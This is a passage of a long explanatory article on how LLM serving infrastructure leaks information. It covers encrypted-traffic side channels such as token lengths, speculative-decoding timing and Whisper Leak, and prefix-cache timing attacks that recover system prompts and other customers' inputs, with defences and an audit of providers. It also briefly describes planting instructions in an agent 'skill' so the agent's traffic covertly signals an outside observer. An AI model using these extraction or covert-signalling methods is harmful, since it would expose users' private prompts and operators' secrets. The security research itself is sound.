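# Infrastructure security and the leakage of AI system behaviour

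## What does an AI service run on, and what in it is confidential?

Infrastructure security protects the computers, networks and software that a service runs on, and the information that passes through them. For services built on large language models (the AI systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and similar products), that information includes what people ask, what the model answers, and how a company has built and tested the model. Encryption and access controls protect this information, but some of it still leaks because shared machines give off signals, such as the timing and size of messages, that depend on private data. Following one request from the keyboard to the answer shows where those signals arise.

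### From the keyboard to the provider

Suppose someone types a question about a blood test into a chat application. The application sends it over an encrypted connection, normally using Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind the padlock in a web browser. The application and the server agree on a cipher, the server proves its identity with a certificate, and they establish a shared secret key to encrypt everything that follows.

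The encryption hides the words of a message but not their length. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) explains that an encrypted message is the size of the original plus a small constant. Anyone monitoring the connection can therefore tell how big each message is, and can also see when it was sent and which server it went to. TLS 1.3, the current version, allows both ends to disguise the size of their messages by padding them, but doesn't require it (Packt, *Record padding*).

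When a user asks Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to fix a bug, the agent chooses an action, runs a tool on the user's computer, sends the output back and chooses the next action. A single fix takes dozens of requests, according to Yu and Nathan (2026), in *Speeding up agentic workflows with WebSockets in the Responses API*.

The request may pass through a gateway, a service that forwards a customer's requests to one of several inference providers. These are companies that run trained models (which is called "inference") and answer requests to them. The encrypted connection ends at the gateway, which opens a new one to the provider, so the gateway holds the request in plain text before passing it on.

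At the provider, the request first reaches ordinary processors, or CPUs, where software validates it, runs safety classifiers on it and chooses which model should answer. A program called the tokeniser splits the text into tokens, the words or parts of words that a language model reads and writes, and gives each one a number. This does not conceal the text. *A Survey of LLM Inference Systems* (Pan and Li, 2025) notes that the conversion follows fixed rules and that the application converts the model's output tokens back into text in the same way.

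The model usually reads more than the question about the blood test. According to OpenAI's guide to prompt caching, the company's models first read a hidden system message from OpenAI, then definitions of the tools they may use, then the application developer's instructions, and then the conversation. An operator's standing instructions, which come before the user's message, are called the system prompt.

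A popular model runs in many identical copies, and a load balancer picks which copy answers each request. In vLLM, an open-source serving program, the load balancer scores each copy by multiplying the number of waiting requests by four and adding the number already running, according to Gordic's *Inside vLLM*. It then picks the copy with the lowest score. For example, it would pick a copy with no requests waiting and twelve running, which scores 12, over one with three waiting and five running, which scores 17.

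### Inside the model

The model itself runs on graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many calculations in parallel. A large model's parameters, the learned numbers that make up the model (also called weights), don't fit in one GPU's memory. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model, has 1.6 trillion parameters, according to LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026). At half a byte to one byte each, they take up 0.8 to 1.6 terabytes, while an H100, a common data-centre GPU, has 80 gigabytes of memory.

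So engineers split the model up. They can divide the matrices inside each layer, put successive layers on successive machines, or, in models whose layers contain many small "expert" networks, distribute the experts across machines. *Tackling the Data-Parallel Load Balancing Bottleneck in LLM Serving* (2026) describes how providers combine these methods. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes running an earlier DeepSeek model on 12 machines with 8 GPUs each.

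The work on a request has two phases. In prefill the model reads the whole prompt in one pass. In decode it writes the answer one token at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next. What links the phases is an operation called attention. For every token the model computes three lists of numbers: a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. It then updates the token's representation by adding

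u = softmax(q·Kᵀ) V

where the rows of *K* and *V* are the keys and values of the tokens before it. The product q·Kᵀ scores how well the token's query matches each earlier key, softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and *u* is the weighted average of the earlier values. Pan and Li's example is the word "plant", which may be a noun or a verb: attention to the surrounding words moves its representation towards the right meaning.

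The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change as the answer grows, so the system stores them in a KV cache instead of computing them again. *Vesta* (2026), a paper on scheduling, gives a cache size of 10 gigabytes for one request of 64,000 tokens on a model called Hy3. That is roughly 150 kilobytes for a token whose text takes up perhaps four bytes. *Vesta* also describes the result, which is that GPU memory soon runs out, so providers move caches into the main memory of the same machine and fetch them from other machines when needed. Some providers also run prefill and decode on separate GPUs, because prefill is limited by computing power and decode by memory speed. *Observation, Not Prediction* (2026) identifies a drawback of this, that the cache has to be sent between them. The question about the blood test therefore leaves data derived from it on several machines.

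### Why customers share machines

A tenant is one of several customers whose work runs on the same machines. Few customers can choose to have machines to themselves, mostly because of the cost of decode. To produce one token, the GPUs must read the model's weights from memory, which takes longer than the arithmetic. Serving software therefore groups requests into a batch that goes through the model together, so the GPUs can read the weights once for all of them. Suppose each pass through the model takes 20 milliseconds. A single request would get 50 tokens a second, while a batch of 100 would get close to 5,000 in total. The gain tapers off once arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. After every step, the software removes finished requests from the batch and adds new ones. Masks in the attention calculation keep each request to its own tokens, but the speed at which a customer's answer appears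 depends partly on the other requests in the batch.

Uneven demand is another reason to share hardware. In *A Year in LLM Serving*, Nixon, Durbin and colleagues (2026) analysed a year of traffic on one inference platform, comprising 6.12 billion requests from 314,970 users to 9,174 models. (The paper calls the platform CompanyX, but the released data carry the name Chutes.) Most models had busy periods and long quiet ones, when dedicated GPUs would have sat idle. Models that are busy at different times can take turns on the same GPUs.

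Thousands of requests may begin with the same long system prompt, and every turn of a conversation begins with all the earlier turns. A prefix cache avoids recomputing this repeated text by reusing KV cache entries when a new request starts with the same tokens as an earlier one. vLLM does this in blocks of 16 tokens. It computes a hash, or short fingerprint, from each block and the previous block's hash, so a match on the tenth block implies a match on the first nine. A new request reuses the longest matching run of blocks and computes the rest. Changing one token near the start prevents reuse of that block and every block after it, which is why OpenAI advises developers to put stable text first.

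Reusing a cached prefix costs much less than processing it again. For most of its recent models, OpenAI charges 1.25 times the normal input price to write a prefix into the cache and 0.1 times to read it back. Over ten requests with the same prefix, the prefix costs 1.25 + 9 × 0.1 = 2.15 times its normal price for a single request, compared with 10 times without the cache. Reuse also shortens the time to first token, the delay between sending a request and receiving the first token of the answer.

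Providers limit this reuse. When OpenAI introduced the feature, it said that organisations do not share prompt caches. Some Anthropic customers have zero data retention, a provider's promise not to store a request or its answer after processing it. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* says that, for these customers, the KV entries and hashes stay in memory until the cache entry expires, and Anthropic then deletes them. The promise does not cover some models.

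Caching can conflict with load balancing, because the copy of the model that has already cached a request's prefix may be the busiest. On the platform that Nixon and colleagues studied, the balancer first finds the few least loaded copies, then picks the one with the most expected cache reuse.

All of this assumes that the software keeps users' data apart. *Here is a GIFT* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this assumption fundamental but often implicit. It has failed publicly at least once, in 2023, when a bug in a caching system let some ChatGPT users see the titles and histories of other people's chats. OpenAI took the service offline to repair it.

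### The answer and the log

Yu and Nathan report that GPT-5 ran at about 65 tokens a second in OpenAI's interface. A 500-token answer would take almost eight seconds at that speed, so most chat services stream the answer as the model generates it. The server turns new tokens back into text, encrypts them and sends them singly or in small groups. The user sees the text appear gradually while a matching series of encrypted messages crosses the network.

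What stays behind is a log. The one that Nixon and colleagues released has no prompts or answers in it. For each request it has the model, an anonymised user number, the machine, the start and finish times, the time to first token, and the numbers of tokens read, written and reused from the cache. That is still a fair amount. From the user numbers, models and token counts, the researchers pieced together which requests probably belonged to the same conversation: if one request plus its answer fits just inside the next request from the same user, the next is likely its continuation. (The log has no conversation labels to check the guesses against.)

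### Five kinds of secret

Prompts and answers obviously need protection, and so does the KV cache. The cache contains no text, but the system computes it from the prompt and answer, and Shi and colleagues treat both the cache and the prompt as the user's private property.

System prompts belong to the companies that write them. They may contain business rules, instructions on what to refuse, or the results of months of trial and error that a competitor would like to copy. Users also have an interest in system prompts, because the prompts shape every answer.

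Design and serving choices include model size, hardware, weight compression and batching rules. Some organisations publish these details. LMSYS, for example, reported that its 96-GPU set-up produced 22,300 output tokens a second per machine, at a cost of 20 cents per million output tokens. Developers of closed models usually keep such figures confidential, but outsiders may still be able to learn about their systems. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how an outsider can use tiny numerical differences between hardware platforms to identify a system's components.

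A company keeps records of how the system has behaved, such as test results, incident reports and complaints, in its documents and databases. These records don't travel along the path of a request, and the public has a stronger claim to see them than to see a stranger's chat.

These four kinds of information make up a system's behaviour in a broad sense, covering what goes in and comes out, the instructions and machinery that shape it, and its history. Model weights are a different kind of secret. They hold no list of past answers, but anyone with a copy can run the model without the company's knowledge, ask it any question and reproduce any of its behaviour. When a developer has released the weights, as with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, they are no longer secret, but users' prompts remain as private as those sent to any other model.

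### Who stands where

| Observer | Place on the path | What they can see without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Someone on the network (internet provider, government, café Wi-Fi) | Between the user and the gateway or provider | Size, timing and destination of encrypted messages |
| Another tenant | On the same machines, through their own account | Their own answers, and how fast these arrive |
| The operator (gateway, inference provider, cloud company) | At the servers | Text during processing; logs |
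| An insider | Inside the operator or the model's developer | Whatever their job gives them access to |
| A thief | Outside, until a break-in succeeds | Very little |
| An auditor or citizen with a legitimate claim to know | Outside the path | What the company publishes or agrees to show |

The same model can have different operators. Anthropic processes the data on its own interface, whereas the cloud provider does so on Amazon Bedrock, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*. Trusted execution environments are parts of a computer designed to keep the text in memory that the machine's operator cannot read. For the auditor, unlike the other observers in the table, the problem may be too little leakage, and an audit gives the auditor access on agreed terms.

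One way to get at a secret is to break the encryption, which means recovering the key or the message from the scrambled data. Nobody is known to be able to do this with modern TLS. Another way is to break into a place where the data are already unencrypted, through a software flaw, a stolen password or a bribed employee, and copy them.

Reading a side channel requires neither. The *side channel* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, covers inferences about a secret from a program's running time or memory use, or from physical effects of the hardware such as power consumption. Suppose the service streams the answer about the blood test one token per message. All else equal, a message containing "Unfortunately" is ten bytes longer than one containing "Yes", and encryption preserves the difference. McDonald and Bar Or say explicitly that this is not a flaw in TLS. The observer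 doesn't get the secret itself and has to infer it from the pattern.

A patch closes a software flaw, usually with little loss of speed. Shi and colleagues designed their system to keep users' data apart even if an attacker has taken over the serving software, and one version also guards against the operator. They don't address side channels, and refer readers to other defences, which tend to reduce efficiency. In OpenAI's ten-request example, switching off the prefix cache to remove the timing difference that reveals cache use would raise the cost of the shared prefix from 2.15 units to 10.

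## What can someone watching the encrypted traffic learn?

When a chat service streams its answers, an internet provider or a stranger on the same café Wi-Fi can often guess what a conversation is about from the size and timing of the encrypted messages. In 2024, such an observer could sometimes reconstruct the first sentence of an answer word for word from the same information.

### Why length survives encryption

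The ciphers in modern TLS preserve a message's length because they combine each byte of the message with one byte from a random-looking stream generated from the key. They then attach a short tag that lets the receiver detect tampering. This tag is part of the small, constant number of bytes that encryption adds to every message. McDonald and Bar Or contrast these ciphers with others that work on blocks of, say, 16 bytes and round each message up to a whole number of blocks, which slightly obscures its length.

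When a server sends a document in one piece, an observer learns only the document's length, but when it streams an answer, the observer can learn the length of each token. *What Was Your Prompt?* (Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "I have an itchy rash". Tokenisers usually attach a space to the word that follows it, so the five tokens are 1, 5, 3, 6 and 5 characters long. If the server sends them one at a time, the observer sees five messages of those lengths, each plus the constant. In 2024, several services sent the whole answer so far again with each new token, so the observer only had to subtract each message's size from the next. The observer can also measure the time between messages, which depends on how fast the model produced each token.

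### Turning token lengths back into text

A list of token lengths fits a huge number of sentences. There are nearly 800,000 ways to complete "She has a ____ and a ____" with a four-letter noun and a five-letter noun. Weiss and colleagues narrowed the possibilities by treating the problem as translation. They trained T5, an openly available language model, to turn token lengths into English, using some 550,000 ChatGPT answers paired with their token lengths. One copy of the model guessed the opening sentence, and another guessed each later sentence using the previous guess as context.

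Chat assistants' predictable wording made their encrypted replies easier to infer. They open with the same disclaimers and the same cheerful introductions to recipes and travel tips. When the researchers trained their model on ordinary web text instead of ChatGPT's answers, its success rate on opening sentences fell from 55% to 5%.

The paper's headline figures, that the attack accurately reconstructed 29% of answers and found the topic of 55%, apply only to the opening sentence. For whole answers, the figures were 5% and 38%. The test for finding the topic was lenient. A guess that alcohol harms "sleep patterns" counted as a success when the real sentence was about "liver function". On traffic captured from ChatGPT's web services, the attack found the topic of 36% to 53% of opening sentences, depending on the service and the time of day. On OpenAI's programming interface, which sent tokens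 in pairs, the figure was 18%.

Still, 11 of the 16 services that Weiss and colleagues examined exposed their token lengths, and providers responded. *SkillWatermark* (2026), a later paper on agents' traffic, reports that padding and token grouping have since made this attack ineffective.

### The rhythm of speculative decoding

A large model can check several proposed tokens in about the time it needs to produce one. In speculative decoding, a small "draft" model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them together, keeping the guesses up to the first mistake. Speculative decoding saves the provider money, but it makes the timing of the answer depend on its content, because predictable text comes out in bursts and difficult text comes out more slowly.

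In *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, Carlini and Nasr (2024) measured the response times of OpenAI's models. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 was as fast on easy requests, such as counting to 100, as on hard ones, such as writing a program. The April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo was twice as fast on the easy ones. They then recorded traffic from the ChatGPT website and trained a neural network on message timings and sizes. From a single answer, the network could tell medical questions from programming questions about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. About half the time, it could identify which of ten languages the answer was in.

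These signatures can become outdated. An attack that Carlini and Nasr trained on GPT-3.5 worked for about a month and then suddenly did no better than chance, presumably because OpenAI had changed how it served the model. Attacks on two Claude models worked just as well at the end of the month as at the start.

Timing is also noisy, since busy servers and congested networks disturb it. In *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024) used message sizes instead. If the server sends all the tokens from one round of guessing together, a bigger message means more guesses were right. They put a model on a cloud server more than 1,500 miles away and tried to identify which of 50 medical questions a user had asked. They identified the right question 77.6% of the time using message sizes, compared with 14.4% using timing and 2% by random guessing. When they set the model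 to vary its answers more, accuracy using message sizes fell to 24%.

That experiment assumes that the observer has the exact list of questions. When the researchers reworded the questions, in tests on three other versions of speculative decoding, accuracy was between about 19% and 40%. Padding every token to the same length doesn't stop this attack. Accuracy stayed above 50% with padding, because the number of tokens in each message still varies.

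### Whisper Leak

In Whisper Leak, an attack by McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft, the observer only has to decide whether a conversation is about one chosen topic. This is easier than recovering text or picking a question from a list.

The topic was whether money laundering is legal. The researchers had a language model write 100 phrasings of the question and sent each one 100 times to 28 commercial models. For comparison, they sent 11,716 unrelated questions from the website Quora, once each. They added random extra spaces to make every request unique, so that the providers' caches would not distort the timing. They kept 20 of the 100 phrasings out of training and used them to test whether the classifiers could recognise new wordings.

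They tried three kinds of classifier on the sizes and delays. LightGBM builds a long series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. An LSTM is a neural network that reads a sequence step by step. DistilBERT is a small language model, and the researchers translated the sizes and delays into a vocabulary of invented words for it.

A classifier's precision is the share of the conversations it flags that are about the topic, and its recall is the share of conversations about the topic that it flags. The classifier gives each conversation a score, and the observer sets the threshold for flagging it. Raising the threshold usually improves precision, and it either lowers recall or leaves it unchanged. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) averages precision over all levels of recall. A perfect classifier has an AUPRC of 100%, and random guessing has an AUPRC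 equal to the share of test conversations that are about the topic, which is roughly half here.

McDonald and Bar Or write that 17 of the 28 models scored above 98%. In their table of results, 12 are above 98%, one is at exactly 98.0%, and 17 in total are above 97%. Either way, the leak was widespread, affecting models from OpenAI, Mistral, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Most of it came from packet sizes rather than timing. On Mistral Large, the best classifier scored 100% with sizes alone and 64% with timing alone.

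Google's Gemini models did better, at 82% to 84%, and Amazon's Nova models did better still, at 71% to 78%. Gemini 1.5 Flash sent about 55 tokens per message, which leaves far fewer message sizes to analyse. Batching can't be the whole explanation, because Nova Pro sent one token at a time.

### One conversation in ten thousand

Almost half the conversations in the experiment were about money laundering, but hardly any would be in real traffic, so McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to a setting with 10,000 ordinary conversations for every one on the target topic. At that ratio, they report 100% precision at 5% to 20% recall for 17 of the 28 models, and at 50% recall for eight of those 17. On Microsoft's security blog, they conclude that a government or internet provider "could reliably identify" people who ask about sensitive topics.

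How much weight can that bear? Let *r* be the recall and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of ordinary conversations that the classifier wrongly flags. For each target conversation there are on average *r* correct flags and 10,000 × *f* false ones, so

precision = r / (r + 10,000 f)

A projected precision of 100% means that the classifier raised no false alarms on the ordinary questions in the test, but its true false-alarm rate could still be above zero. If that rate is *f*, the chance of seeing no false alarms among *n* ordinary questions is (1 − f)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *f* is about 3/n, so a test with no false alarms can't rule out rates up to roughly that level.

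McDonald and Bar Or don't state *n*, but it follows from their other figures. Four models drop from 100% precision at 20% recall to exactly 10.5% at 50% recall. One false alarm among 2,343 questions, a fifth of the 11,716, produces that number: 0.5 / (0.5 + 10,000/2,343) = 10.5%. With *n* at 2,343, the false-alarm rate could be as high as 3/2,343, or 0.13%. At 10% recall this gives

precision = 0.1 / (0.1 + 12.8) ≈ 0.8%

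In terms of whole conversations, an observer looking for ten people among 100,000 others would find one of them and might also wrongly flag up to 128 people. The test results are consistent with a precision from about 0.8% to 100%.

Repeating the test helps only a little, because all five trials used random splits of the same 11,716 questions. Even if none of those questions raised a false alarm, precision could still be as low as 3.8%. To show that at least half the flags are right at 10% recall, the researchers would need about 300,000 ordinary conversations without a single false alarm. Random Quora questions are also easy to distinguish from the target. Real traffic includes questions about tax evasion or bank reporting rules, and the answers to those may look much more like the target. McDonald and Bar Or call their precision figures projections, limited by the amount and variety of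 their data.

So the experiment shows that the traffic carries information about the topic, but not that a government could reliably pick out individuals. Even at the pessimistic figure, the list of flagged people would be useful to a patient observer. Only 0.8% of them would have asked about the topic, but that is more than 75 times the rate in the population the list came from. The observer could shorten the list by waiting to see who is flagged twice. Every classifier also improved as the researchers gave it more training examples from a larger collection of 121,111 conversations with GPT-4o.

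iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* reported in 2025 that there was no sign of anyone using the attack in the wild. This is only weak reassurance, since someone who merely records traffic leaves little trace.

### Padding, batching and decoys

The obvious remedy is to stop message sizes from varying with token lengths. After Weiss and colleagues' work, Cloudflare did this by adding a string of random length to each streamed message. McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers of Whisper Leak in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI deployed defences in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI added a field called "obfuscation", filled with random text, and Microsoft copied this for its Azure cloud service. Some other providers declined to act, and several never replied.

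Providers can also batch tokens, sending several in each message, or inject decoy packets at random moments. The table gives results for all three approaches. The figures from McDonald and Bar Or are AUPRC. Those from Wei and colleagues show how accurately the attack picked the right question out of 50, for the version of speculative decoding that leaked most.

| Defence | Tested by | Without | With | Cost |
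|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | McDonald and Bar Or | 97.5% | 92.9% | Some extra bandwidth |
| Batches of 5 tokens | McDonald and Bar Or | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in jumps |
| Decoy packets | McDonald and Bar Or | 98.1% | 93.3% | 2 to 3 times the traffic |
| Random padding, up to 48 bytes | Wei and colleagues | 100% | 27% | 5 to 8 times the text size |
| Batches of 20 rounds | Wei and colleagues | 100% | 52% | Longer waits between updates |
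| Padding to a fixed 1,024 bytes | Wei and colleagues | 100% | 2% (chance) | 230 times the text size |

The results in the first three rows look weak partly because McDonald and Bar Or chose GPT-4o-mini, for which every defence they tried did little. In their simulations, sending tokens in batches of five removed most of the risk for most other models. But Alibaba's Qwen models already sent 4.4 tokens per message, and the attack still scored 99% on them, so a provider can't assume that batching works without testing it.

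The 230-fold increase in the last row covers only the text of the tokens. Streamed messages also carry formatting, and Carlini and Nasr found about 150 bytes of it around every token from Claude 3. Including those bytes, the whole message grows less than eightfold.

Microsoft considers the attack no longer a practical risk on padded Azure traffic, even with an AUPRC of 92.9%. An AUPRC in the low nineties can still mean a great many false alarms when the target topic is rare. In the main experiment, before any padding, the attack scored 93.4% on GPT-4o-mini on Azure, but the rare-topic calculation gave a projected precision of only 2.3% at 10% recall. Microsoft's judgement is about this attack, and McDonald and Bar Or accept that better methods could change it.

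A stronger attack had appeared a month before they published. In *NetEcho*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) looked at seven common ways of deploying a chat application and found full defences in only one. Large vendors pad their own traffic, but a small company that builds a medical assistant on someone else's model usually can't change how the answers stream. The researchers assumed that the observer uses the same application as the victim and can collect sample conversations along with their traffic. A language model then writes text that fits both the samples and the victim's traffic, and revises its guess at the question. On medical and legal applications, this recovered about 70% of the information in each conversation, by a measure that combines matching characters, phrases and meaning. *SkillWatermark* points out that the method relies on the structured vocabulary of such fields, so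 we shouldn't expect 70% on open-ended chat.

Users can partly protect themselves. Microsoft suggests turning off streaming where possible, keeping sensitive topics off untrusted networks, and using a VPN, which sends traffic through an encrypted tunnel to another company's server. Without streaming, an observer learns little more than the answer's total length and how long it took. A VPN hides the destination from the café's Wi-Fi, but bursts of traffic keep much of their pattern inside the tunnel, and researchers have long used such patterns to identify which websites people visit.

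### Agents leave a longer trail

An agent that fixes a bug or reviews a contract sends dozens of requests, and the pattern of those requests depends on the job. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026), teams of two to five agents worked on ten kinds of task, including bug fixing, contract analysis and clinical reasoning. A classifier identified the kind of task from the encrypted traffic between the agents and their model about 85% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. With traffic from only one agent in the team, it was right 67% to 78% of the time, depending on how the team was organised.

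Hiding message sizes would not have been enough to prevent the attack, because accuracy was still 54% to 59% when the researchers removed every feature based on message size or volume and left the timing and order of the exchanges. But the attack depends on knowing how the agents work together. When a classifier was trained on teams in which everyone talks to everyone and tested on teams that worked through a central planner, or vice versa, its accuracy was only 52%.

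The same benchmark covers ordinary chat. The classifiers sorted prompts to ten small open models into six categories, such as coding, mathematics and summarising, with 67% accuracy from the answers' traffic alone, compared with 17% by chance. (The figures here come from the detailed results. The abstract gives higher ones, 76.7% for prompts and up to 90.7% for agents' tasks.) The test conditions favour an attacker, because the observer knows that every conversation belongs to one of a few categories, and the researchers recorded the agents' traffic on the machine itself, with no internet in between. Their models had at most about 15 billion parameters, and the commercial models in Whisper Leak date from 2025 or earlier, so neither study covers the leading services of late 2026.

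*SkillWatermark* describes an attacker who alters an agent's traffic rather than only observing it. The attacker plants innocuous-looking instructions in a "skill", an add-on that tells an agent how to do something. These instructions shape the agent's traffic so that its pattern encodes information for whoever is watching.

### The price of a steady stream

A server could remove both signals by sending messages of equal size at equal intervals, with dummy messages whenever no text is ready. *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (2026) argues that no system that prioritises efficiency can eliminate leakage. It estimates that constant-rate schemes need over 100% extra bandwidth, too much for practical use, and recommends minimising the leak within a fixed limit on extra bandwidth, such as 10%. Schemes that add only occasional padding use less bandwidth, but recent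 classifiers still reach accuracies above 90% against them.

Those overhead figures come from general web traffic, which is far more irregular than a chat answer. Carlini and Nasr calculated that sending a token every 10 milliseconds would add almost no delay but 50% to 300% more bandwidth. At one token every 80 milliseconds, the extra bandwidth falls below 10% and each token arrives 4 to 13 milliseconds late, which is within the budget. The server would also have to disguise when the answer ends, or its length would still show.

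Models have become faster since that calculation. Sending one token every 80 milliseconds gives 12.5 tokens a second, while GPT-5 generated about 65. At the slower rate, a 500-token answer that now takes eight seconds would take 40. Sending five or six tokens in each message, padded to a fixed size, would restore the speed, and the text would appear in small groups.

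## What can other customers of the same service learn?

A customer of an AI service can sometimes discover that another customer recently sent a particular text, without seeing any of that customer's traffic. The leak comes from the prefix cache, which lets a model avoid reprocessing text it has already processed. In 2024, researchers found caches shared between customers at seven commercial providers. The largest providers now keep each organisation's cache separate, but gateways that forward all their users' requests through one account can undo this separation.

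### Why a quick answer is revealing

Suppose a law firm sends a 3,000-token contract to a model and asks for a summary. A few minutes later, another customer with a copy of the contract sends it to the same model. If the two share a prefix cache, the model doesn't have to process the contract again, and the first token of the answer arrives early. The second customer learns that somebody has been working on the contract, though not who.

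*The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (Song, Pang and colleagues, 2024) estimates the size of this effect. With a model of 7 billion parameters on an A100 GPU, processing one token takes at least about 0.045 milliseconds, while loading its stored keys and values takes about 0.00035 milliseconds. The contract would therefore take 135 milliseconds to process but only one millisecond to load, a difference that is easy to measure. For a single token, the difference is far smaller than the ordinary variation in internet delays.

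Some services charge less for cached tokens, so each answer includes a count of the input tokens that came from the cache. Customers of these services can detect cache hits without timing responses.

### Guessing a text in pieces

A partial match also counts as a hit, so an attacker can confirm a text piece by piece. For example, a clinic's application might fill in a patient's sex, age and blood type, in that order, at the end of a form that the attacker already knows. With 2 sexes, 100 ages and 8 blood types, there are 2 × 100 × 8 = 1,600 combinations. An attacker who can detect each extra matching piece can guess the sex, then the age, then the blood type, keeping each correct value in place, which takes at most 2 + 100 + 8 = 110 guesses.

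If the pieces of a text have C₁, C₂, …, Cₙ candidates, guessing them one at a time takes at most C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₙ attempts, while guessing the whole text at once can take C₁ × C₂ × … × Cₙ. For eight words from a list of 2,048, that is 16,384 guesses compared with about 3 × 10²⁶.

The serving software determines how small the pieces can be. vLLM matches prompts in blocks of 16 tokens, so the patient's sex, age and blood type could all fall in one block, and the attacker would again need 1,600 guesses. Blocks give less protection when the attacker already knows all but one piece of the text in each. SGLang, another open-source serving program, can match prompts token by token, and both of the main laboratory attacks used it.

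### Stealing prompts in the laboratory

Song and colleagues tried to steal a chatbot's system prompt. They ran the chatbot on a local network, using SGLang and a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama. The attacker first sent an ordinary message, which put the chatbot's system prompt in the cache. The attacker then sent a guess at the prompt's opening directly to the model and timed how long the first token took to arrive.

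Comparing a single timing with that of a prompt with a deliberately wrong ending identified 88% of hits but misclassified 10% of misses as hits. Repeating the measurement ten times for each guess raised the share of hits identified to 99% and cut the share of misses misclassified to 0.3%. Every guess also enters the cache and would look like a hit the next time, so the attacker had to push out the old entries before measuring again. Fifteen irrelevant requests did this in about five seconds, and the attacker could then make the chatbot reload its system prompt. This method wouldn't work against a prompt that a stranger sends only once, because the attacker couldn't make the stranger send it again.

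The attack chose its guesses with a smaller Llama model trained on system prompts. Both the training prompts and the 200 targets came from the same collection of more than 350,000 synthetic prompts, so the model had been trained on text similar to the targets. The attack recovered tokens with 89% accuracy, using an average of 5.57 guesses and 111 requests per token. But it ends when it fails to recover a token, so at 89% accuracy it recovers about eight tokens in a row on average (0.89/0.11). For the more successful half of the targets, the researchers recovered an average of 11.58 tokens, about one short sentence. The longest recovery was 81 tokens, which took 10,260 requests.

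*I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used the order of responses rather than their timing. SGLang's default scheduler moved requests with the longest cached beginning to the front of the queue. The researchers placed their guesses between two batches of dummy requests. A correct guess came back before the second batch, and wrong guesses came back after it.

The test used one GPU, a 13-billion-parameter Llama model and 1,333 prompts. In the table, the template is the fixed part of a prompt, and the input is what the user adds. The reported success rates include prompts that the attack recovered only in part, so the table also gives the share recovered in full, calculated from the paper's counts.

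| What the attacker already knows | Reported success | Recovered in full | Average guesses per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| The template | 99% | 99% | 50 to 132 |
| The input and the model's answer | 98% | About 93% | 18 to 59 |
| Nothing about the prompt | 95% | 81% | 126 to 212 |

The last row overstates the attack's success, because three-quarters of the prompts were short, regular instructions. The attack fully recovered only 31% of 180 prompts from a commercial marketplace, which were full of emojis, typos and odd formatting. The guess counts also exclude the dummy requests, and the researchers assumed that the attacker had a copy of the target model to generate guesses.

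Knowing the template greatly reduces the number of guesses needed. Wu and colleagues extracted the user's sex, age, weight and height from one health prompt in 60 guesses. Recovering the token "Frank" from a question about the Frankish Kingdom took 4,093 guesses without background knowledge and 24 with it.

Some applications also use a semantic cache, which stores whole answers and reuses them for questions with a similar meaning. A cached answer arrives in milliseconds, while a new one can take seconds, so an attacker can infer from the response time whether a victim asked a similar question, without knowing the exact words. In tests on GPTCache, an open-source semantic cache, Song and colleagues distinguished cached answers from new ones with 81.4% accuracy on one try and 95.4% after five.

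### The audit of commercial services

Neither laboratory attack shows whether real companies shared caches between customers. Gu, Li and colleagues tested 17 providers for this in September and October 2024 (*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, 2025).

The researchers collected two sets of response times. For expected cache misses, they sent prompts of 5,000 random letters, which nobody else would have sent. For expected cache hits, one account sent such a prompt, and a second account then sent another with the same first 95% and a different ending. If the provider didn't share caches between the accounts, the two sets of times should look alike.

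Gu and colleagues compared the two sets of response times with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap, at any point in time, between the shares of responses that had arrived in each set. The test gives the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets came from the same distribution. The researchers required a probability below one in 100 million to conclude that the distributions differed, and lowered the threshold further when they ran several tests on the same service. Each test used 250 response times per set and cost at most $8.44.

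Tests detected caching at eight providers, seven of which shared caches between unrelated customers: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI and Azure, the sharing affected an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers for uses such as search. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared caches only within an organisation, as both companies' documentation stated.

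The count of eight is a minimum, because timing tests can miss a cache. DeepSeek reported cached tokens in its responses, for example, but the researchers found no difference in speed. The reported token counts confirmed that DeepSeek didn't share cached prompts between users. After the researchers disclosed their results, at least five providers made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or correcting their documentation. OpenAI fixed its embedding model before the paper was published.

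The audit also revealed that the embedding model was a decoder, assuming that it was a transformer, the standard design for language models. OpenAI had never published this. The model responded faster to texts with a familiar beginning and a new ending. A decoder can reuse the cached keys and values for the beginning, because each token depends only on earlier ones. An encoder can't, because every token's representation depends on all the others, so a new ending changes the keys and values at the beginning. Separating customers' caches doesn't hide such details, because a customer can run the test with a single account.

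Gu and colleagues couldn't turn their audit into a practical way of reading prompts. Over the internet, they couldn't reliably detect one additional cached token, and repeating a measurement put their own guess in the cache.

### Gateways put customers back together

A provider can only separate the accounts it sees. A gateway gives each customer their own key, but it usually forwards their requests to the provider under the gateway's own account, so all its customers look like one organisation to the provider.

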